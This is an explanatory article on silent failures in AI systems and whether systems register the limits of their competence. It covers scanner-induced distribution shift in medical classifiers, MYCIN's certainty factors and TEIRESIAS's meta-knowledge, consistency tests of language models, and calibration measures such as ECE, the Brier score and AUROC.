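# Failure Without Warning and AI Systems' Awareness of the Limits of Their Competence

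## What it means for a system to fail without warning

An AI system fails without warning when it gives a wrong output and nothing distinguishes that output from a right one. This is usually called a silent failure. Every system handles some cases badly, but people can tolerate many of them if the system flags them, because someone can then step in. From the rule-based programs of the 1970s to the language models of 2026, researchers have studied where a system's competence ends and whether anything in the system registers that limit.

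Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The classifier learned the patterns for each category from its training data, many thousands of X-rays labeled with the correct answer, all taken on one make of scanner. The hospital then buys a scanner of another make. The first patient scanned on it has pneumonia, but the classifier returns "no pneumonia, 97%". The percentage is the classifier's confidence, which its developers intend to express how likely the answer is to be right. The screen looks just as it did the day before, and the doctor sends the patient home.

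One wrong answer given with 97% confidence is weak evidence that a classifier is poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier's confidence matches how often it is right, so it still gets about three in a hundred answers wrong at that level. But suppose it reports about 97% confidence on each of 200 images from the new scanner and gets only 120 right. That is 80 errors, when the doctor had reason to expect about six.

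The cause in this story is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) distinguishes shifts like this one, where the images still belong to categories the classifier has, from shifts that introduce something of no known category, such as an X-ray of a foot. It also separates both from mistakes on familiar material, though any of the three can result in a silent failure.

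One remedy is abstention, in which the system declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. The hospital might send every case below 90% confidence to a radiologist and accept the rest, but that rule would not catch an error made at 97% confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this as the normal situation for image classifiers in use, where software automatically accepts confident predictions, including the wrong ones.

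### How steep the fall is, and whether anything signals it

A system's competence boundary is the limit of the set of cases on which it meets a stated standard of accuracy. How steeply performance drops at the boundary is a separate question from whether any signal accompanies the drop. People often conflate the two when they picture the boundary as a cliff, with good performance up to the edge and a sudden fall beyond it. This image is familiar from descriptions of expert systems, the early rule-based programs. Ordinary devices can fail suddenly or gradually, and either kind of failure can occur with or without a signal.

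| | Signalled | Unsignalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A pocket calculator adds correctly up to the largest number its display can hold, then shows an error. | A counter in a program passes the largest number it can store, wraps round to a wrong value and carries on. |
| **Gradual** | A phone's map loses precision among tall buildings and draws a wider circle around the user's position. | A clock with a weak battery loses a little more time each day, and its face looks the same as ever. |

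A gradual decline in performance can do more harm than a sudden one. The clock loses accuracy gradually and makes people miss trains, while the calculator harms hardly anyone even though its performance drops as steeply as possible. With a gradual decline, most answers just past the boundary are still right, but users have no single moment at which to notice that something has changed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same separation in their measurements. They study agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files or changing a booking. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a text, and can therefore answer questions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered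 conditions (a tool that times out, a date in another format) by its accuracy under normal ones. An agent that drops from 80% success to 40% gets a robustness score of 0.5 whether or not its confidence drops. They measure predictability by comparing the agent's confidence with its actual successes.

How steeply a model's performance falls on images from a different make of scanner can vary widely. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) split each of seven public medical image datasets in two by scanner manufacturer, trained separate models on the two parts and tested each model on both. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. A model trained to find prostate tumours in MRI images from Siemens scanners fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makes, while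 the model trained on the other makes lost only 0.035 on Siemens images. A chest X-ray model fell from 0.917 to 0.801. CT models lost only 0.02 on average, which Guo and colleagues attributed to more standardised equipment.

Changing the scanner supplier ruined one model's performance and barely affected others. These figures don't show whether the models signalled their failures, because AUC on the new scanner doesn't measure whether confidence fell too. They are also weaker evidence about how steeply performance falls than they appear to be. Each comparison has only two points, the old scanner and the new one, and a drop can only be called abrupt relative to a scale of distance from the training data, which exists for blur but not for makes of scanner.

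Developers also can't count on finding a drop in performance beforehand. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that classical stress tests on mammograms suggested minimal degradation, but performance fell substantially on images from other scanners, by amounts that varied by scanner. The new test it proposes predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of model-scanner combinations but still underestimated its size.

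### Signalled and unsignalled failures in engineering

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers had a vocabulary for failure without warning well before the current wave of AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Parts of the system called detecting mechanisms check whether the service is correct. A failure is signalled if a mechanism detects it and issues a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The mechanisms can themselves fail, either by warning when nothing has gone wrong, which is a false alarm, or by giving no warning when something has.

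Avižienis and colleagues also use the phrase "silent failure" in their taxonomy, but they mean that a system delivers no output at all. Safety engineers often prefer this outcome, since a system with no output misleads nobody. What AI researchers call silent failures correspond to unsignalled failures in the taxonomy. Abstention is closer to its degraded mode, in which the system alerts users that it is offering a reduced service, which can go as far as a safe shutdown.

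The detector makes this definition difficult to apply to AI. In a conventional computer, a check can take far fewer resources than the work it checks. For example, one spare bit is enough to reveal that another bit in a stored number has flipped. No comparable check exists for "this X-ray shows no pneumonia". With only two categories, a perfect detector of wrong answers would amount to a perfect classifier, since reversing every answer it flagged would make them all correct. Developers therefore tend to rely on confidence, which usually comes from the same network as the diagnosis, trained on the same images. Avižienis and colleagues warn that faults with a common cause tend to produce errors that the detection mechanisms in place cannot tell apart. A new scanner could well be such a cause, since it may affect both the diagnosis and the confidence.

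Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, describe silent failures as cases where both the classifier and its confidence score fail. They compared nine ways of computing confidence on four biomedical tasks, using corrupted images, images from new clinical sites and unfamiliar variants of disease. None reliably prevented silent failures. Results could reverse even within one kind of shift. A method that beat all the others on skin images from one cancer centre fell short on images from a hospital in Barcelona. They add that good calibration would not be enough. A classifier that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score doesn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

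Detectors have improved since. Shin and Kim's detector matched or beat the standard confidence score in 382 of 385 tests under shift, but that baseline is weak, so many failures could still go undetected. Any detector with a threshold also has to trade missed failures against false alarms. If the hospital sends every case below 99% to a radiologist, it catches the patient with pneumonia but also flags many patients whom the classifier had right. Flagging every case would catch every failure, but it would make the classifier useless to the hospital.

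### What "awareness of limits" can mean

When people say that a system knows its limits, they may be talking about a document, a number or a statement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Designers can document some of a system's limits. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. On 997 patients it got 5.5% of referrals wrong, about the same as the two best retina specialists in the comparison. One network maps the tissues in the scan and another makes the diagnosis from the map. The designers state that the mapping network needs retraining for a new generation of scanner. They know this limit, but the software acts on it only if somebody programs a check on the scanner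 type. Where such a check is possible, it takes little effort and is dependable, but it covers only the limits that somebody foresaw.

Awareness can also mean a statistical signal of error, a number computed from the system's workings that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Confidence is the most familiar example but may not be the best one. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) describes a model that outlines cancers on medical images. A small classifier fitted to the model's internal states detected failures that its output did not show. "Feeling" overstates this finding, which is a correlation between internal states and mistakes. Still, it means that a clinician may see no sign of a failure even though the model contains the information needed to flag it. This kind of awareness is limited, because the signal marks individual cases as risky without describing what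 the model cannot do.

A system could give an explicit account of the limits of its competence. It might report, for instance, that it reads adult chest X-rays from two makes of scanner and has not been tested on children. A user can consult such an account before handing over any case, which a case-by-case signal does not allow. Language models easily produce these accounts on request, since their training text is full of similar sentences, but an account is useful only if it matches how the model performs.

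None of the three requires consciousness. A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery runs low correctly signals that it will soon fail, and nobody supposes it feels anything. In each case the test is to compare the document, the number or the statement with a record of errors.

### When there is no clean line to know about

So far we have assumed that the boundary of a system's competence exists whether or not anything detects it. That assumption looks doubtful when a model answers the same easy question correctly most times, but not always.

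Google DeepMind published a test of this behaviour on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 elementary prompts, in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. With four attempts and only the best one counting, they passed every family. A stricter measure credits a model with a family only if it gets all four variants right on repeated attempts, and the same five models averaged 85.8% on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score at 92.4%, about ten families short of perfect, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-of-four score and the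 strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These numbers overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam does establish that a model plainly able to answer a question can get it right on some tries and wrong on others.

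Suppose a model gets the mug question right nine times in ten. The question is almost certainly inside the model's competence boundary if the standard is one success in four attempts, but outside it if the standard is success every time. The picture and the wording are identical on every attempt, so no feature of the question separates the nine good attempts from the bad one. The answers differ because language models usually select their words partly at random.

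Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed. Consistency is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both have 90% accuracy over a hundred tasks but differ in consistency. If one fails the same ten tasks on every run, it scores 1, and somebody could list its limits. If the other fails every task one time in ten, it scores 0.64, and its limits can't be listed this way.

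The models in Humanity's First Exam fall between these two. If a model with 97% accuracy made errors at random, it would get all four attempts at each of four variants right only about 61% of the time. The observed rate was much higher, at 85.8%, so the errors must cluster in certain families. They also cluster by type. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest parts of that were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A designer, or in principle a model, could know that counting things in pictures is risky. That is real knowledge of a limit, but it isn't enough to tell which of the counting answers are wrong.

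The most anyone could know in advance about the mug question is the probability of a correct answer, nine in ten. A model that reported exactly that probability would be right about its limits, but it would still give the wrong answer one time in ten, with the same reported probability. Any better indication of which answers are wrong has to come from the attempt. Asking again and comparing the answers exposes some of these errors, but it takes more computation and doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. Instability can also be informative in classifiers. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models had lower recall on the images whose predictions were most sensitive to small alterations, meaning that the models missed more of the disease present, even though their confidence was high.

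## Expert systems and the missing knowledge of their own scope

Few rule-based programs carried an account of what they covered, though they seem well suited to it. Such a program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, so the limits of its competence don't shift between attempts as a language model's can. People can also read its knowledge, because specialists helped write it down as separate rules. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) listed eight features of the state of the art in expert systems, which are programs built to match human specialists in a narrow field. One was "little knowledge of own scope and limitations". Buchanan added that the programs gave little guidance on whether a new problem was appropriate for them.

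Much of the argument concerned one program, MYCIN, which Buchanan and others at Stanford University developed in the 1970s. It gave doctors good advice on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), describes a test on randomly selected hard cases in which outside experts disagreed with MYCIN's recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own specialists.

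### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's medical knowledge was kept separate from the program that applied it. The knowledge consisted of about 450 rules, each with a premise and a conclusion, and another 500 to 1,000 plain facts, such as which parts of the body are normally sterile. Rule 184, printed in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979), applies when an organism's category is unknown and the organism is Gram-negative (one of two large groups distinguished by a standard dye test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. The rule gives weak support, 0.3, to the conclusion that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

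MYCIN worked backwards from the question to the evidence. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule that concluded something about identity and checked the premises. If a premise mentioned the organism's category and MYCIN had not yet established it, MYCIN first applied the rules for finding the category. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. MYCIN tried all the relevant rules, even after one had succeeded, and then chose drugs to cover the most likely and most dangerous candidates. The candidates came from a fixed list of 120 organisms.

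### What a certainty factor measures

The 0.3 in Rule 184 is a certainty factor. To set these numbers, MYCIN's builders asked medical experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the premise was true. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis *h*, the factor roughly corresponds to

(P(*h*|*e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)),

where P(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence *e*, and P(*h*|*e*) is its probability afterwards. This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A factor of 0.5 would raise a hypothesis from 60% to 80%, but it would raise another from 1% to 50.5%. The factor alone therefore doesn't say how likely the conclusion is.

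When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the second rule removed a fraction *y* of the doubt left by the first. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, in either order. MYCIN disregarded support of 0.2 or less, so two rules at 0.1 each, which combine to 0.19, were not enough to put *Streptococcus* on the list of suspected organisms. But thirteen rules at 0.3 each combine to 0.99. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that many small pieces of evidence would eventually raise every hypothesis to that level, and that the method relies on few rules applying at any point.

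Suppose that two rules, at 0.6 and 0.5, support organism A in a patient who actually has organism B. B produces the same test results as A, but researchers identified it only after the program was finished. (*Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, was such an organism for MYCIN.) The premises of both rules hold, so the support for A is 0.8, the same as in a patient who has A, because the formula *x* + *y*(1 − *x*) has no term for an organism that the rules leave out.

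Suppose an expert then adds a rule that supports B at 0.9 on the same findings. The support for A stays at 0.8, because MYCIN calculated the support for each organism separately. The doctor now sees B ranked above A, but A's score was the same when the rules could not reach the right answer. Probabilities that have to add up to one would at least have changed when B was added, but before that they would have added up to one over the wrong organisms.

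The builders came to doubt that the factors measured belief. A recommendation to treat for *Streptococcus* combined the chance that the patient had it with the risk of leaving it untreated, so *Major Lessons from This Work* suggests reading the factors as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes how the group gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading. The factors are therefore hard to check against a record of right and wrong answers, since nobody promised that conclusions at 0.8 would be right 80% of the time. The method still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

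### Which gaps MYCIN could flag

MYCIN signalled some of its failures, in the sense used in fault-tolerant computing. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that the program displayed "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered a bacterium whose name it did not recognize. Buchanan writes that if too many facts about the patient were missing, it reported to the doctor that not enough was known about the case for reliable conclusions.

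An expert system can easily check for unfamiliar words by looking them up in its vocabulary, and for missing facts by counting those its rules require that haven't been entered. But it has no similar list of the rules it should contain, so it can't detect a missing rule in the same way. MYCIN, for example, retrieved whatever rules it had about an organism's category, with no record of how many there should have been.

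Davis describes what amounts to a small controlled experiment on this point in a demonstration of TEIRESIAS, a program he wrote to help specialists correct MYCIN's rules. He deleted one rule from MYCIN and ran the case of a patient with bacteria in the blood. MYCIN named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert in the demonstration objected that MYCIN should have left out *Pseudomonas* and included *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*.

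All three errors resulted from deleting the rule. Without it, MYCIN could not infer that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The category therefore stayed unknown, which met the first condition of Rule 184 ("the category is not known") and helped that rule apply. MYCIN counted the result as evidence for *Pseudomonas*, and its list of organisms looked like any other. Once the expert supplied a replacement rule, Rule 184 no longer applied, a rule that used the family name could run, and the list was correct.

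MYCIN's main protection against gaps like this was redundancy. Buchanan explains that if many facts and many lines of reasoning support the same conclusion, losing a few should do little harm. Redundancy reduces the number of failures but doesn't flag the ones that remain, and here deleting a single rule caused three errors. Davis picked the rule because it would show off many features of TEIRESIAS, so we can't infer from this case how often a missing rule did this much damage.

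An expert system can also accept a nonsensical case if it is described in familiar terms. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that McCarthy once told MYCIN, out of mischief, that a sample came from a male patient's amniotic fluid, and MYCIN accepted it. It adds that people without medical training, including one of the book's authors, ran into similar absurdities through ignorance.

### The cholera case

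The input in McCarthy's best-known example also passed the vocabulary check. For a patient with the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the patient would most likely have died long before the two weeks were up.

McCarthy gives the case as an example of MYCIN not knowing its limitations, but the program's design suggests a reason for the mistake. By McCarthy's account, MYCIN could represent information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not about illness or death. Its rules went from findings to treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient. Later in the same lecture, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy adds that the case involves two simultaneous processes, the drug acting on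 the bacteria and the damaged gut losing fluid. Representing ordinary knowledge about concurrent events was then a major unsolved problem in AI.

A specialist who thought of it could have fixed this one case by adding a line about replacing fluids. MYCIN would still have had no concept of a patient dying from one thing while being treated for another, so it could have made similar mistakes with other diseases. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that missing concepts were harder to repair than missing rules. The builders were always tempted to add a few more rules before rethinking the framework, so they expected to be slow to find its basic limitations.

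The case shows that MYCIN could confidently prescribe treatment for a case outside its scope when the description used only terms the program had. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought this kind of behavior ruled out any use beyond experiments, because MYCIN "doesn't know its own limitations". The case isn't evidence of how well MYCIN handled the blood infections and meningitis it was meant for, since it is a single example that a critic chose from outside that scope.

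### TEIRESIAS and knowledge about knowledge

One response was to give programs meta-knowledge, or knowledge about their own knowledge. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) describes four kinds in TEIRESIAS, which differ considerably in how much they help with gaps in a program's knowledge.

| Kind | What it describes | Use in finding gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule model** | Patterns among the existing rules on one topic | Can show that a new rule lacks a clause its neighbours have |
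| **Schema** | The structure of one type of data, and its links to others | Guides the questions TEIRESIAS asks about a new item |
| **Function template** | The order and type of the items in a piece of a rule | Lets a program take rules apart, which the other kinds depend on |
| **Meta-rule** | Which rules to try first, or to leave out | None directly |

MYCIN's meta-rules dealt with efficiency, though they sound closest to a sense of scope. For a pelvic abscess, one of them gave rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae priority over rules mentioning another group of bacteria. Davis and Buchanan stress that meta-rules concern whether a rule is likely to be useful, not whether it is valid. A meta-rule could make MYCIN skip a rule that would probably fail after a lot of computation, but it did not identify rules that would succeed and give a bad answer. The builders had little use for meta-rules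 because MYCIN normally ran every relevant rule anyway, and they could put the one or two that made good medical sense into the ordinary rules.

Rule models come closer to giving a system knowledge of its own scope. TEIRESIAS built them automatically by collecting the rules on a topic and recording which attributes tended to appear in them and which appeared together. Its model for rules about an organism's category drew on six rules. Among these, rules that included the infection type and sample site also tended to include the portal of entry, the route by which the organism entered the body.

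In the demonstration, TEIRESIAS caught an omission in the replacement rule. As first typed, the rule was roughly that if the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence, 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compared the rule with its model and found no portal of entry. It printed "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis", pointed out that most such rules also mentioned the portal of entry, and offered to write the clause. It proposed the gastrointestinal tract, because that was the portal recorded for the current patient, and the expert accepted. TEIRESIAS then suggested adding a conclusion about the organism's identity, which most such rules also had, but the expert declined.

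TEIRESIAS's check is useful and can pick up regularities that the expert never put into words, but it measures how closely a new rule resembles earlier ones. Davis grants that the proposed clause was only a plausible guess, and that TEIRESIAS may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path" if the existing rules are wrong or are a poor guide to later ones. TEIRESIAS also had nothing to check until the expert had noticed that MYCIN's answer was wrong and started to type.

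TEIRESIAS could also suggest what an expert should teach it next. When asked, it went through its rule models from weakest to strongest, ranking them by the number of rules behind each and the strength of those rules' conclusions. It might report that only two rules could identify an organism as enterococcus and request another. Davis calls this a very primitive way for a program to gain "knowledge of where it is ignorant".

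TEIRESIAS had mixed results as a working tool. Much of its rule editor went into EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, which others used to build new expert systems. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that in very simple fields, experts could probably use such tools with little training. In complex fields, experts seemed to have less time to spend, and the project's attempts to manage without knowledge engineers, who turn a specialist's knowledge into rules, largely failed.

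### Why the rules cannot reveal a subject they never mention

A topic with two rules came near the top of the list of weak topics, but a topic with none did not appear, because TEIRESIAS needed at least two rules to build a model. Lowering the minimum to zero would only partly solve this. An attribute without rules is not necessarily a gap. Davis gives the example of a patient's name, which MYCIN had no rule for deducing and did not need one. The list would also still omit topics for which MYCIN had no attribute, such as dying of dehydration.

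A low rule count is also ambiguous. Davis points out that three or four rules may cover one subject fully, while a hundred are too few for another. The program would have to compare how much its rules cover with how much there is to know about the subject, and the rules don't contain that second amount.

No program can determine from an expert system's rules alone whether a gap in them will matter where the system is used. Suppose two hospitals have identical copies of MYCIN, and cholera is common near the second but never occurs near the first. The missing advice about fluids can then harm patients only at the second hospital. Anything a program computes from the rules alone will be the same at both, so it can't warn the second hospital without also warning the first. To distinguish them, it needs information from outside the rules, such as a list of the diseases that local doctors treat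 or a record of the cases it got wrong.

Some programs searched rule sets for missing rules, with some success. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built one for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment (*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, 1982). Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues applied another, CHECK, to a wide variety of systems and report that it helps find gaps that both the expert and the knowledge engineer have overlooked (*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, 1987).

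This is compatible with the argument about the two hospitals, because a checker can find missing combinations only of the attributes that the rules already use. Suppose the rules for a drug's dose use two ranges of white-cell count and three stages of treatment, which makes six combinations. If the rules cover five of them, a program can list the sixth so that a person can decide whether it needs a rule. But if the dose should also depend on kidney function and no rule includes it, the program can't detect the omission. Suwa and colleagues describe their aim as verifying that a set of rules "comprehensively spans the knowledge of a specialized domain". The check can support that claim only if someone has already chosen the right attributes.

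People have ways of judging what they don't know. Davis cites a rule of thumb that Carbonell and Collins described in 1973, "if it were true I would know". Somebody who has lived on a street for thirty years can say there is no cinema on it without having memorised that fact, because a cinema would be hard to miss and they have never seen one. This inference depends on their estimate of how well they know the subject, so they wouldn't try it with a street in a city they had visited once.

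Reasoning from ignorance is risky without such an estimate, and MYCIN had none. Rule 184 depended on the category being unknown, but nothing checked whether MYCIN had the rules to determine it. Davis suggests that a good solution to incompleteness would let the program itself use the heuristic.

### General knowledge as a cushion

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, proposed a different remedy. They wrote that expert systems operate on "a high plateau of knowledge and competence" until they reach its edge, and then "fall off precipitously". People are competent over a broader range, and their competence declines more gradually beyond it because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can draw on general electronics, then on knowledge of what usually goes wrong with electrical devices, and finally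 try hitting it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's plateau is a metaphor, and they give no measurements of how accuracy declines as cases become less familiar. Their example of a bad fall is an imaginary skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Davis's demonstration looks less like a steep fall, since the list still correctly included *E. coli* after the deletion. Lenat and Feigenbaum's complaint also differs from Buchanan's, because a gentler fall would mean fewer bad answers just past the boundary but would not by itself make it possible to identify them.

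General knowledge could supply a warning in some cases. A program with the facts that only living things get diseases and that cars are not alive could reject the car, but it would have to apply those facts at the right moment. MYCIN accepted the amniotic fluid for a male patient even though one of its rules set pregnancy to "no" for all male patients.

The engineer also has the advantage of realising that the circuit is unfamiliar, which the example takes for granted. A program can fall back on general knowledge when none of its specific rules applies. But MYCIN produced a specific recommendation in the cholera case, so a program that used general knowledge only when it had no answer would not have used it there.

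Encoding everyday knowledge would also take a great deal of work. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a writer can assume a reader knows many hundreds of thousands of everyday things, perhaps a few million. Buchanan quotes an estimate that one expert system grew by about two rules a week, once its builders had found and corrected the errors. At that pace, a million rules would take more than 9,000 years. This figure overstates the time needed, because "water flows downhill" takes less work to encode than a rule about meningitis and many people can work at once, but it gives an idea of the scale. Lenat and Feigenbaum also acknowledged that they had less hard evidence for the value of broad knowledge than for the value of specialised knowledge.

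Lenat had begun to build such a store, called Cyc, in 1984 and led the work until 2023. People entered millions of statements about the everyday world, but other expert systems never came to share Cyc as a foundation, which would have properly tested the idea. Language models have since picked up broad general knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules, and this plainly widens the range of questions they can handle. But the best of them still got a few elementary questions wrong in Google DeepMind's exam, so broad knowledge hasn't removed the need for a warning.

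### Relying on the doctor

McCarthy thought it possible that MYCIN didn't need knowledge of its limits, because its users had that knowledge. McCarthy wrote that the program did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". A doctor given the cholera advice would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too, and would look elsewhere for how. McCarthy suspected that some of the worry about misled doctors arose because programmers always come to think their users are idiots.

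This is a fair answer to the cholera case, where the failure looks absurd because the missing knowledge is something any doctor should have. It's weaker when the failure looks plausible, as with the deleted rule. Only somebody who already knew that *Klebsiella* belonged on the list could have noticed it was missing, and a doctor with that knowledge had less reason to consult MYCIN.

MYCIN's builders let doctors question the program to help them judge its advice. A doctor who asked why MYCIN needed a fact would see the rule that required it, and one who asked how it had reached a conclusion would see the rules behind that conclusion. MYCIN could also explain why it had rejected a hypothesis, by finding rules that might have applied and working out why they had not. These explanations could expose a bad rule. In the case of the deleted rule, they would have shown Rule 184 and its four conditions,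 all of which held, but the doctor would still have had to ask why the category was unknown.

No hospital ever tested how often practising doctors would catch MYCIN's mistakes. Its builders had meant to try it on the wards, but they stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, and doctors never used it routinely. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes this to expensive computers, the narrow range of infections covered and a tiresome interface.

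Some of the same researchers then tried an experimental version of ONCOCIN in which the doctor first stated a treatment plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. Doctors working this way have at least thought about the case before they see any advice. But they could still take the program's silence for approval when it has no rule that applies.

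## Calibration, and why it fails when the inputs change

Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, a neural network's confidence is meant to match how often its answers are right. (A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.) Anyone with enough labelled cases can check the match, and developers can adjust the confidence to improve it. But they test and adjust on the cases they have, and the match may not hold if the inputs later change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

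### How to measure calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p* from 0 to 1,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is *p*) = *p*.

The probability on the left runs over the cases the classifier meets, which will matter below.

No finite sample can settle whether the equation holds exactly, since confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

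ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average.

The Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the confidence, and averages the squares over all answers. Lower is better on both measures.

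Suppose a classifier labels ten X-rays, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |
| **All** | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | | **ECE = 0.15** | 2.25 ÷ 10, so **Brier = 0.225** |

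ECE is easy to read, which probably explains its popularity, but it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can also cancel out, making ECE too small. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for reasons like this. A more basic problem is that confidence scores can be useless even when ECE is zero.

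### Calibrated but unable to flag anything

Bungert and colleagues pointed out that a constant confidence has this defect. Suppose a second classifier gives the same ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.6. Six are right, so its ECE is 0.

This classifier lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC from the scanner study, often written AUROC, with right answers as the positive cases and wrong answers as the negative ones. The table gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. The classifier that always reports 0.6 ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

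The Brier score responds to both properties, because it splits into three parts:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the Brier score of the constant classifier. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall 0.6. Both groups differ by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. Reliability penalizes miscalibration and is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.04, so reliability is 0.025. The Brier score is therefore 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.225, as in the table.

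A developer who sees the table could relabel the confidence levels, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. That repairs the calibration, removing the reliability penalty and lowering the Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because relabelling doesn't change the order of the X-rays, so it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

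The last layer of a classifier produces one score per category, and the scores can be any size. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For category *k* with score *z*ₖ, the probability is

exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the categories. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A score of 3.5 for "no pneumonia" and 0 for "pneumonia" gives 33.1 / (33.1 + 1), or 97%.

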